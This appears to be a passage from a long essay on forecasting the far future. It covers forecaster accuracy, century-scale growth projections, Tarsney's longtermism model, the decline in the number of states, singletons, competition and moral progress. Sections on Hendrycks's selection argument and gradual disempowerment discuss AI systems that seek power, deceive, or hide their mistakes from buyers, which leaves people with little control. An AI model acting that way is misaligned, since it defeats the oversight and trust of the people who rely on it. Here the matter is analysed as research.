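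*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives some of the scores as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on nuclear weapons over 25 years, the hardest of the nuclear questions. The specialists' advantage grew as the horizon lengthened. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and the highest score was 0.86, for the five-year forecasts.

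These scores are surprisingly high, and the paper suggests that the questions were relatively easy and the forecasters unusually good. In 1988, it took little skill to judge that North Korea was more likely than Denmark to build a nuclear bomb. AUC also measures only the ranking, so a forecaster who doubled all their probabilities would get the same score, even if the new numbers were much too high. A good ranking would still be useful for claims about final states, because it could show which of two permanent outcomes is more likely. But there are no past cases of permanent outcomes to learn from, unlike the nuclear programmes and border changes that forecasters could draw on in 1988.

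Most forecasters in a large group can also be wrong in the same direction. In 2006 and 2007, a Japanese government survey asked economists to forecast the country's growth over the next ten years. Most of their forecasts turned out too high (Morikawa 2020, *Most long term growth forecasts by economics researchers biased upwards*). The 2008 financial crisis, which came soon after the survey, probably explains part of the error.

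### Growth over a century

Climate economists need growth forecasts that extend much further than ten years, because richer societies emit more carbon dioxide but can also afford to adapt. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses projections that cover about 300 years, the time needed to include nearly all the damage that counts in its calculation.

*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) estimated economic growth to 2100 by surveying experts and by analysing past variation statistically. Both methods gave much more uncertainty than earlier climate studies had assumed. The main estimate was that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

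Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, fitted a model to output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In the model, each country's output depends on a worldwide trend and on the country's very slowly changing position relative to that trend. The growth rate of the worldwide trend can drift, unlike in the simple random walk. If the models are right, each range below has about a two-thirds chance of containing the true figure.

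| Forecast of output per person | Average growth a year | Final level, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2010–2100 (Christensen and colleagues) | 1.0% to 3.2% | 2.4 to 17 |
| World, next 100 years (Müller and colleagues) | 1.1% to 3.0% | 3 to 19 |
| United States, next 50 years (Müller and colleagues) | 0.6% to 2.7% | 1.3 to 3.8 |
| United States, next 100 years (Müller and colleagues) | 0.7% to 2.6% | 2 to 13 |

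The last two rows show that average growth can become more certain with distance while the level becomes less certain. Across all the countries, the range for average growth typically narrowed from 2.7 points over 50 years to 2.2 over 100, because good and bad decades partly cancel out. The random walk formula produces a similar narrowing. But the level can still become less certain, because even a small error in the growth rate compounds for twice as long over a century.

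Forecasts of direction are again much more reliable than forecasts of level. If the uncertainty in Christensen and colleagues' forecast follows a normal distribution, there is only about a 3% chance that the average person in 2100 will be poorer than the average person was in 2010. Neither model draws on any example of the events that could make this figure badly wrong, such as a collapse of civilisation, since nothing of the kind happened in the twentieth century.

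Müller and colleagues tested their model by fitting it only to data up to 1977 and forecasting the following decades. Its forecasts of individual countries' positions relative to the worldwide trend were too optimistic, with about half of the results falling in the bottom quarter of the predicted range. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better. These tests cover at most 40 years and include only a handful of overlapping results for the worldwide trend, so they are weak evidence about how reliable forecasts are a century ahead.

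They also admit that 118 years of data contain almost no information about how much the worldwide growth rate drifts over the long term, so they had to choose a plausible range themselves. Assuming more drift lowered the growth forecast and widened its range. A forecast 1,000 years ahead would depend even more heavily on the assumed amount of drift.

### Tarsney's model

Even a good forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. According to longtermism, what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. Tarsney, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asks whether this view still holds given that the effects of actions tend to fade.

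Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would soon produce benefits worth about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would very slightly raise the chance that a civilisation exists in a thousand years. That difference could last for a very long time, but later events, which Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, might cancel it. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation anyway. After either event, it would no longer matter whether the research had worked.

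An earlier draft, Tarsney (2020), sets out the full equation. In simplified form it is:

expected benefit = p × the sum, over all later years t, of (value of civilisation in year t × e^(−rt))

Here p is how much the money raises the chance that a civilisation exists in a thousand years, when t is 0. r is the yearly rate of nullifying events, and e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by year t.

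In the published paper, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, p is only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney estimates that $1 million buys 20,000 hours of work, about two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. His value for p implies that all that work together would raise the chance by one percentage point.

The result depends mostly on r and on whether people settle other stars. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the value of civilisation grows roughly with the cube of time, as the resources within reach do. The research then beats the health programmes if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the next century, which implies a risk of about 0.0069 a year. If that risk continued beyond the next thousand years, it would be about 50 times too high for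 the research to beat the health programmes.

If people stay on Earth, the research has to meet a much harder standard. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 billion people live there in good health for as long as civilisation lasts. The benefit is then 10 billion healthy years each year, and the research is the better choice only if nullifying events happen less than once in 50 million years.

The two versions differ so much because the sum is more sensitive to r when value grows cubically. With constant value, the sum is proportional to 1/r, so making r ten times smaller makes the future ten times as valuable. With cubic growth, the sum is proportional to 1/r⁴, so the same change makes the future ten thousand times as valuable. In the cubic case, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that r is ten times lower than their best guess would therefore get about 99% of the expected benefit from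 that 1% chance.

This explains why Tarsney's conclusion is mixed. If people should simply maximise expected value, uncertainty about r strongly favours the research. But that result may depend almost entirely on tiny chances of enormous benefits, and many people doubt that it is reasonable to act on those. He chose most of his figures to be unfavourable to longtermism, which strengthens the expected-value case for the research but doesn't remove the doubt about relying on tiny probabilities.

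### What is easy to predict may be hard to change

Tarsney can confidently predict that the observable universe will contain between 100 and 10¹⁰⁰ stars a billion years from now. The number is easy to predict for roughly the same reason that nobody can do much to change it. He can also point a laser at the sky and predict where some of its light will be in a billion years. He can both make and foresee that change, but it doesn't matter to anyone.

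The same tension affects trend arguments. In the earlier energy example, five independent technologies with a 30% chance each gave an 83% chance of cheap energy. Stopping one of them lowers that chance only to 76%. With only one such technology, cheap energy would be much harder to predict, but stopping that technology would lower the chance from 30% to zero. A trend with many independent causes is robust because it is hard to interfere with, even for people who want to improve the future.

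Tarsney thinks the main obstacle to affecting the distant future is ignorance, particularly about which changes would last, rather than a lack of power. He imagines someone who knows the true chances of every outcome of every action. That person could write a book of instructions for governments and other important actors, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. Ordinary people could write the same words but don't know which ones to choose.

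Whether a change has a lasting effect depends on whether the outcome is permanent. In the earlier example, A has a hazard of 0.1% a year and B has a hazard of 0.3%. If A and B are absorbing states, and people double A's hazard for 50 years before it returns to normal, the chance that the world ends up in A rises permanently from 25% to about 28%.

Suppose instead that A and B are two forms of government, and that the world can switch back and forth between them at the same rates as before. A forecaster would again give A a 25% chance in the distant future. Doubling the rate of switches to A for 50 years would raise its chance to about 28% at first. But after 1,000 years the chance would have fallen to 25.1%, because later switches would have cancelled nearly all of the effect.

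The two cases give the same long-range forecast, but people now can make a lasting difference only in the first. Extinction is the clearest example of an absorbing state, which can't be left once it is entered, and a lock-in of values by advanced AI might come close to being one. Most other kinds of change, including new laws, borders and forms of government, have often been reversed, so anyone who expects such a change to last for thousands of years needs to explain what would stop later generations from undoing it.

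## From competition to who controls the far future

A change can last for thousands of years without anyone protecting it if the people who adopt it keep outcompeting those who don't. Farming replaced hunting and gathering in this way. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. A trend argument based on selection generalises from such cases to the claim that whatever spreads, wins or gets copied becomes common, whichever technology makes it successful.

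Some people have used this reasoning to argue that competition between states will eventually leave a single power in control of the world. Others have used it to argue that competition will instead continue indefinitely and shape the future in ways that almost nobody would have chosen.

### From half a million villages to 193 states

The anthropologist Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, estimated in 2005 that the world had about half a million self-governing political units in 1500 BCE, most of them single villages. By 2005, the number had fallen to 193. He called the trend towards a world state irresistible, though he thought reaching one would take hundreds or even thousands of years.

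He attributes the trend to wars whose losers had nowhere to go. In the Amazon, villagers who lost a war could clear another patch of forest and start again. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow river valleys between desert, mountains and sea. Once the valleys filled up, the losers had to stay and obey the winners. Chiefs who ruled several villages then fought each other, and the strongest eventually built kingdoms and states.

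States also arose early along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus, where desert surrounds the farmland. The Maya had no such barriers, so Carneiro added that crowded neighbours can also trap the losers. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because most places where states arose were crowded. If the theory is right, it now applies to the whole Earth, since almost all habitable land is claimed.

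A simple count of states treats Monaco and China as equals. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, instead used an effective number of states, a measure that political scientists also apply to parties:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of all the states' shares)

If one state has half the world's land and five others have a tenth each, the squares of their shares add up to 0.25 + 5 × 0.01, or 0.30, so the six states count as about 3.3. Taagepera took the areas from historical atlases, which leave out most small ancient groups, but this matters little because the square of a tiny share is almost zero.

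By area, the effective number fell from close to a million about 5,000 years ago to 24 in 1995. The curve that fits best is

effective number by area = 1,300 × e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. On this curve the number halves every 365 years and reaches 1 in about 3800. A similar curve for shares of world population halves every 870 years and reaches 1 in about 4300.

Taagepera also reports earlier projections by Raoul Naroll, Louis Marano and Carneiro. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) extrapolated a measure of political integration covering 289 archaeological cases and 12,000 years. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) extrapolated the growth of the largest states in *How Top States Have Become Larger*. They return to the effective number of states in the next chapter of their book, *How the Number of States Has Decreased,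 and What Is Ahead*. The forum post *One World Government by 2150* bases its projection on the record number of voters in a single election.

| Projection | Quantity extended | Single world state |
|---|---|---|
| *One World Government by 2150* | Largest election | about 2150 |
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of past empires | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | about 2300 |
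| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | about 3500 |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | Effective number by area | about 3700 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by area | about 3800 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by population | about 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Largest state's share of land | about 4400 |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | Effective number by population | about 5000 |
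| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration | by 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Most populous state's share of people | about 5300 |

The dates are more than 3,000 years apart, and the earliest ones have the weakest support. The record for the largest election has doubled about every 30 years, reaching 642 million voters in 2024. But elections also grow when populations grow or more people gain the vote, and neither requires states to merge.

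Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up 24 years later, leaving Russia with about three-quarters of its land. Taagepera remarks that someone could have made the same assumption about the British Empire seventy years before Naroll.

Carneiro's date of 2300 requires the number of political units to fall much faster than it has so far. Between his figures for 1500 BCE and 2005, the number halved about every 309 years. At that pace, 193 states would become one around the year 4350. To reach one by 2300, the number would have to halve every 39 years.

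Uncertainty about the ancient world also changes the projected dates. Taagepera arrived at nearly a million early groups by assuming that each controlled about 100 square kilometres. The opening chapter of the 2024 book *More People and Yet Fewer States* puts the starting number of tribes and states at only tens of thousands. An exponential curve from one million in 3000 BCE to 24 in 1995 CE reaches 1 in about 3490 CE, while a curve starting from 50,000 reaches 1 in about 4070 CE.

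Taagepera and Nemčok stress that projections are not predictions, but conclude that, if the past is any guide, a world state is highly unlikely much before 3000.

### The reversal since 1945

The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and now has 193, mostly because colonial empires broke up. The effective number of states by area also rose, from 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, to 19 in 1990 and 24 after the Soviet Union collapsed.

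This reversal is only weak evidence that the long trend has ended. On Taagepera's curve, the effective number falls by only 12% in 70 years, but the actual figures have been up to ten times higher or lower than the curve. Longer reversals have happened before. In the late 1100s, the world's largest empire was less than half the size of Persia's seventeen centuries earlier, but within about a hundred years the Mongols had built one ten times larger.

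The population figures are a bigger problem for the trend. By population, the effective number had already fallen to about 5 around the year 100. It returned to that level after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995. Taagepera describes it as essentially stationary since the year 100, so although states have come to control more land, people have not become noticeably more concentrated in a few of them. Population is probably the more relevant measure, since a world state would have to govern people.

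Taagepera also points out that record-breaking empires often grew by claiming land where few people lived, such as the Asian steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. States have now claimed nearly all such land outside Antarctica. Any larger state would have to absorb other states, which is harder.

Conquest may no longer be the main way political units grow. Graber (2015) offers two interpretations of the twentieth century. Either political growth stalled despite population pressure and war, and will resume by force, or it took a new form, in which countries gave up a little independence to join the League of Nations and then the UN. He finds a strong statistical relationship between voluntary federation and population density. But he has only eleven data points, one per decade, and many unrelated things rose along with population in the same period.

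*Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes another obstacle. Each leading power has been larger than the last relative to the whole system, but that trend seems to have "hit a wall" because no existing state is large enough to replace the United States as it declines.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, projects forward the trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He concludes that life originating on Earth will probably form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxes.

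A singleton could be a world government, but a sufficiently powerful AI system would also qualify, and so would a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton could allow much disagreement and variety among its members, as a democracy does. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

The definition is so broad that we can't use the dates for a world state to predict when a singleton would form. A country or company with a decisive lead in AI might create one much sooner by preventing everyone else from catching up. Bostrom thinks better surveillance and lie detection would also help one form, while cryptography might make central control harder. A catastrophe could increase support for a singleton, since both the League of Nations and the UN followed world wars.

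He suggests that a singleton might be permanently stable, but the historical trend does not support this. The median large state kept more than half of its peak area for 130 years, a figure that has not changed in 5,000 years. If a world state faced the same yearly risk of breaking up as these states, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 0.5%. A singleton would have no foreign rivals, which contributed to the fall of many empires, but it would still need some new way to prevent rebellion and civil war.

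### Competition without a winner

No state has ever ruled the whole world. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls this a simpler lesson from the same history and considers what would happen if competition never stopped. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

A future can meet this definition without being bad, and not all competition counts. For example, businesses might compete under rules that a society deliberately set up. A compromise is still a choice, even if it leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied.

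Farming is Assadi's main historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, so most people would probably have rejected farming if they could have voted on it. But any group that refused to farm risked losing its land to groups that farmed.

He describes two ways that competition could have a permanent effect. If technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that work best with the final technology could spread everywhere and never become obsolete. Competition could also change what the people or machines in charge want. Even if they later gained control over their future, they would choose according to values competition had already shaped.

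Digital minds could change especially quickly because they would be easy to copy and modify. Those that worked hardest might become the most common, whether they worked out of enjoyment or fear. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds might stop being conscious if consciousness gave them no economic advantage.

Modern life may make this look less likely than it is. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels and seem to survive the economic disadvantage. Assadi gives two reasons why such freedom might not last. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, but population growth could remove that surplus once output reaches its limits. Technology also now changes so fast that the best way to organise a society at one level of technology can't spread before the next change.

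### Three ways to stop it

Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination between many governments, or a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could ban practices that are competitive but harmful. It might form through agreement, conquest or a mixture of both.

Coordination can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided the sea into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved to the next spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Countries similarly agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

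Agreements over security are harder. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the territory 60 to 40 and avoid the fighting. But the larger share might make the first country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

Countries could jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, though each would have a reason to sabotage them. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software for nuclear inspections that appeared to work properly but secretly accepted fake warheads. Advanced AI systems might prove their intentions by showing each other their code, but if they resemble today's systems, they may not understand that code much better than we understand our own brains.

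Strong defences would let a group live as it liked without losing its territory. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have moved groups of galaxies too far apart for anyone in one to attack another. A patient group might compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe, and then do what it had originally wanted, if its values had not changed by then.

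Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If each of the three chances is 50%, the result is 12.5%. To get it below 1%, someone would have to be about 79% confident that each condition would hold if the ones before it failed. This may be more demanding than it sounds, because the failures could share a cause. If governments distrust each other too much to unite, they will probably also find it hard to coordinate. If the first chance is 21% but the other two are 50%, the result is about 5%.

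The formula gives a minimum only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, which Assadi does not prove. Competition might be too weak to determine how people live, or circumstances might keep changing too fast for any one practice to win. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI does not seize power first. The calculation is still useful because it shows which claims a more optimistic forecaster has to defend.

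### How competition gives technology a direction

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes how competition can limit a society's choice of technology, a process he calls military–economic adaptationism. People can design and use technologies in many ways, but societies whose choices make them richer or stronger tend to conquer, outlast or influence the others. Societies that fall behind can copy the more successful ones or risk staying different.

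Japan's experience fits this account. Its rulers severely restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries. The arrival of American warships in 1853 made clear that Japan could not defend itself, and within a few decades it had adopted Western weapons and industry. The Japanese made many choices about how to do this, but not changing had become very dangerous.

Dafoe thinks scale matters. Someone studying one factory over ten years will see managers, workers and engineers shaping its machines. Over centuries and across many countries, choices that reduce wealth or power are more likely to disappear. The theory therefore supports claims about the general direction of technology better than claims about any particular machine. It also predicts that this direction would be easier to change if competition weakened.

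Hanson applied similar reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumed little about colonists' technology except that they can't travel faster than light. If some colonists spread faster than others and their descendants behave as they did, the fastest will reach new territory first. We can therefore predict how settlers at the frontier will behave without knowing what most people wanted when they set out.

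A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose habitable systems are 10 light-years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each journey takes 100 years. One group spends 100 years in each new system before sending out more ships, while another spends 1,000 years building a comfortable civilisation first. After 10,000 years, the first group has travelled 500 light-years and the second about 90. These distances are the same even if only one colonist in a thousand belonged to the first group at the start.

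In Hanson's model, behaviour also depends on how crowded space becomes, and colonists decide how long to stay, how many ships to send and how fast to send them. Bostrom cites the model as a prediction that, without a singleton, a race to colonise space would use up resources that everyone could have shared.

Settlers who win the frontier would not necessarily control everything behind it, because slower settlers could keep the systems they already had if defence was easy. The prediction would also fail if colonists changed their behaviour as they travelled, or if a central authority enforced limits before anyone left.

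Leaving Earth might also weaken the trend towards larger states. Taagepera and Nemčok link the jumps in empire size to faster communication. Persia used relay stations to govern distant provinces, and the telegraph later helped hold worldwide empires together. Messages now cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, but they would take more than four years to reach the nearest star. Settlers who lost a war might also be able to leave, like the villagers in Carneiro's account of the Amazon.

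### Would selection favour AI over people?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the US-based Center for AI Safety, applied the theory of evolution to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on some of their traits, and some traits help them leave more descendants.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. Developers make many different systems, build new ones by copying or learning from older ones, and expand the use of those that perform best. Companies and armies that let AI act without waiting for human approval may beat those that don't. He expects that over time this will favour systems that gain power and resources for themselves, by deception if it works, and will leave people with little control.

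AI could evolve quickly because its generations are short. Suppose one type of system makes up 1% of the total and leaves 10% more copies per generation than the rest. It would make up 99% after about 96 generations, which would take eight years with a new generation each month, compared with 2,400 years with human generations of 25 years.

In *The selfish machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that this process looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Farmers bred dogs and cattle to be useful and tame, and developers can likewise select AI systems for obedience. Meeting Lewontin's conditions does not by itself make a system selfish, because the traits that spread depend on what the people doing the selecting want. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI could become very dangerous if it escaped human supervision and reproduced on its own.

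Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also expect people to stay in control. They argue that businesses will have little use for AI they can't control, because it will make too many costly errors. On this view, businesses that use safer AI have an advantage over their competitors.

Hendrycks's argument works best for faults that buyers can't see. A company will quickly stop using a system that steals from it, but it may prefer one that hides its mistakes, because it appears to perform better. Whether such a fault spreads depends on how fast developers find and fix it. Suppose 10% of systems hide mistakes, and this gives them the same 10% advantage in copying. Selection alone would raise their share to 10.9% in the next generation. If developers then corrected a fifth of them, the share would fall to 8.7%. If they corrected only one in twenty, it would rise to 10.3% and keep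 growing.

The three conditions show that selection will have some effect on AI, but they don't show that it will outweigh deliberate design. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often harmful traits give a system an advantage and how often tests detect those traits.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and spread it. If AI takes over more of these roles, the people in charge will have less need to consider what everyone else wants.

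The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles.
2. Organisations that make the substitution outcompete those that don't.
3. As people become less necessary, they lose the influence that came from being needed.
4. Losses in one area spread to others, for example when companies use their wealth to change laws that protect people.

The paper's central claim is that the process could end with people permanently unable to change the direction of their societies, even if no single step looks like a disaster. Governments funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent, since many political scientists think that governments become less accountable when they don't rely on taxes from their citizens. But even those governments need people to run and defend the state.

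One objection is that people could stop working and still own the machines. Retired people already live partly on income from property and have considerable political influence. But property rights depend on a government willing to enforce them. The owners' share of wealth might also shrink slowly. If they spent 2% of their wealth each year while AI-run companies earned the same return and reinvested everything, the owners' wealth would halve relative to the companies' in about 35 years.

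Another objection is that if everyone had a trustworthy AI adviser, people would notice what was happening and could negotiate a way out. But good advice may not be enough when each person or country gains by automating regardless of what the others do. An adviser might correctly tell a company to replace its workers because its rivals are about to. Avoiding this outcome would require the kind of coordination Assadi describes, which AI could make easier by helping to write and monitor agreements.

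The evidence to 2026 does not show that the process has gone far. In the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, most executives had seen no effect on employment. People therefore still have most of the influence that comes from being needed. This doesn't refute the prediction, which is about much more capable systems, but so far the prediction rests on an argument about incentives rather than on a trend.

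### One power or endless competition?

The history of states and the argument for an evolutionary future both begin with competition but lead to opposite outcomes. Competition eventually ends if winners keep absorbing losers, but continues if several powers always remain. The fall from half a million political units to 193 is compatible with both outcomes, because they differ over the last step, from several powers to one. The forecast depends on whether rule by one power or division among several becomes permanent first, which is a question of competing hazards.

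Regional history provides some evidence about that step. China has repeatedly united under one government after periods of division, while Europe has not been united since the fall of Rome. So competition between neighbours doesn't always end with one winner, even over two thousand years. China's unifications were also not permanent, and outsiders ended some of them.

A large and lasting difference in growth between countries would favour a single world power. Assadi considers a country whose share of world output rises from about 15% to 95%. This would take 20 years if the country grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. If the others caught up with its growth rate after five years, its share would stop at about 36%. The speed at which AI methods spread between countries is therefore better evidence of whether one power will dominate than the leader's growth rate.

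Wealth might still not be enough to gain control. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because of its nuclear weapons and artillery. A reliable shield against nuclear missiles would make conquest easier if only one country had it, while cheap and effective defences for everyone would make continued competition more likely.

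It also matters whether a single power could keep its goals longer than past empires did. Assadi suggests that AI systems might do this by storing exact copies of their values, correcting errors and resetting any system that drifts. Researchers can already test a small part of this by checking whether AI systems keep the same goals after retraining, copying and long periods of work. If goals drift despite every safeguard, that power could end up with different values that nobody chose.

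The two outcomes can also occur in sequence. Bostrom allows that a singleton could form because all advanced cultures evolve the same values. It would end competition between them, but competition would already have shaped its values. If a single power instead formed early and later broke up, competition would resume and shape what followed. Assadi points out that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

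## From past progress to whether an AI future would be good

Neither a single world power nor endless competition would guarantee that people have good lives. Many people still expect the far future to be good. They argue that people have been getting healthier, richer and freer for about two centuries, that the causes of this progress are still at work, and that advanced AI will strengthen those causes.

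This argument starts from how well people live, so it doesn't have to assume that more output makes them better off. It still depends on the causes of progress lasting, and whether life has improved so far depends on whose lives count.

### The record

Global life expectancy at birth was about 32 years in 1900. The UN puts it at 73.3 years in 2024, after a fall to about 71 during the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Bank now defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day. It estimates that about 2.3 billion people were that poor in 1990, more than 40% of the world's population, and that the number had fallen to about 800 million, or one person in ten, by 2025.

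Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800. Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981. But the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021. Democracy and women's rights have also spread, though researchers still dispute whether war has declined.

The treatment of farmed animals has got worse. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) that factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, including about 200 million chickens a day.

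The improvements in human life are recent, so a forecast for the year 3000 based on two centuries of progress extends about five times as far into the future as the evidence extends into the past. The abolition of slavery is even harder to extrapolate because each country only has to do it once.

### Whose welfare counts

A rough calculation shows how much the verdict on past progress depends on animals. Suppose an average year of human life was worth 0.5 units of welfare in 1900 and is worth 1 unit now (both figures are invented). The population has grown from about 1.6 billion to 8.3 billion, so total human welfare would have risen from 0.8 billion units a year to 8.3 billion.

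Chickens raised for meat live for about six weeks. If people kill 200 million a day, about 8.4 billion are alive at any time, roughly one per person. The table subtracts their suffering from the human total.

| How bad a chicken's year is, compared with how good a person's year is | Total welfare now, in billions of units (0.8 in 1900) |
|---|---|
| Chickens don't count | 8.3 |
| A tenth as bad | 7.5 |
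| Half as bad | 4.1 |
| Equally bad | −0.1 |

If we count only chickens, their suffering cancels out the progress since 1900 only if a year of a chicken's life is at least about 90% as bad as a year of a person's life is good. But people also kill roughly 100 billion farmed fish a year. If that many were alive at any time and their lives were as bad as the chickens', the threshold would fall to about 7%. Many people would reject even 7%, but it isn't an extreme estimate.

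The verdict on past progress can also change for someone who counts only people. Total utilitarians, who want the sum of wellbeing to be as large as possible, may regret that families have become smaller. Forethought calculates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. To total utilitarians, the absence of those people is a large loss that life expectancy figures don't measure.

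MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that the groups that gained, such as enslaved people, women and workers, could argue, protest and strike on their own behalf, which chickens cannot do. Future people might create digital minds (computer programs that have experiences) and design them never to complain about how people treat them. If such minds made up most of the population, past progress among groups that could speak up for themselves would be poor evidence about how well the far future would go.

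### Did progress depend on human labour?

Rulers and employers had selfish reasons to improve people's lives. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British army turned away many volunteers as unfit to fight. The shock helped persuade Parliament to let local authorities provide school meals in 1906 and to require medical inspections of schoolchildren in 1907. Factory owners needed healthy workers who could read instructions, and a strike could cost them more than a pay rise.

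As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI could remove these reasons by taking over the work and the fighting. Leaders might still choose to look after everyone, but those who didn't would no longer be at a competitive disadvantage.

On the rival view, wealth and the values it encourages produced much of the progress. Surveys in many countries show that as societies industrialise and then move into office work and services, people care less about tradition and survival and more about self-expression. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) describes a single factor behind many such attitudes. Richer nations score higher on this factor, and a nation's score jumps when it suddenly becomes richer. But within a nation, the people who hold these values most strongly are not richer than average, which suggests that living in a rich society affects these values more than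 being personally rich does.

*Predicting Future Morality*, a forum post, discusses Hanson's suggestion that circumstances explain recent moral change better than improved moral reasoning does. Its example is the contraceptive pill, which came before the sexual revolution. If Hanson is right, AI could continue the trend by making societies richer, or end it by changing some other circumstance that mattered more.

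Past trends can't easily show which view is right, because wealth, liberal values and the demand for educated workers all rose together. Countries where they didn't, such as those with governments funded mainly by oil and gas, are more informative. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait have limited political rights but live long lives with generous public services, so a government can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need. The foreign workers who do most of the labour there have even fewer rights. Rich democracies also support people who are too old or ill to work, though pensioners can vote and most have relatives who pay taxes.

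Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gives a 40% chance that progress depended mainly on the need for labour, and a 60% chance that it depended on wealth and values. If it depended on labour, they think there is a 30% chance that ordinary people's lives will keep improving after AI replaces them at work. If it depended on wealth and values, they think the chance is 90%. The overall chance is then 66%. Another fifty years of rising life expectancy before AI replaced human labour would barely change this result, because we would expect it under either view.

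### Upheavals and long-term trends

Two participants in the *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019*, an online discussion about AI safety, disagreed about how far to trust moral trends. One had hoped that humanity could delay building superintelligent AI, for centuries if necessary, while it worked out what to value. People in the field call this plan the Long Reflection.

Recent cultural change in the United States had made this participant pessimistic. Values seemed to change through an unstable competition to display whichever virtues were in favour, rather than through philosophers gradually approaching the truth. The participant's father had lived through China's Cultural Revolution and used to warn that another one could come.

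The more optimistic participant thought wealth makes much moral change predictable. Rich societies have turned against slavery, torture and racism and become more open to gay rights. The optimist predicted that societies will ban meat from animals once artificial meat is cheap and tasty, and will let people choose to die once medicine can cure ageing. But the optimist was much less confident that people would come to care about the suffering of wild animals or of simple computer processes.

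The pessimist answered that Russia and China adopted communism while they were extremely poor, which nobody had predicted from their wealth. The optimist replied that early twentieth-century Russia was rich compared with countries in earlier centuries. This reply is weak because nearly every country since then has also been rich by that standard, so the theory would fit almost any political change.

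The optimist and the pessimist agreed that another Cultural Revolution could happen, and the optimist expected the long-term trend to return afterwards. The pessimist pointed out that this would not help if people built a superintelligent AI during the upheaval and locked their values into it. New technology might also stop future upheavals from fading as past ones had. The optimist accepted that a rush to build AI during an upheaval was plausible and important, but doubted that anything like the Long Reflection would ever happen.

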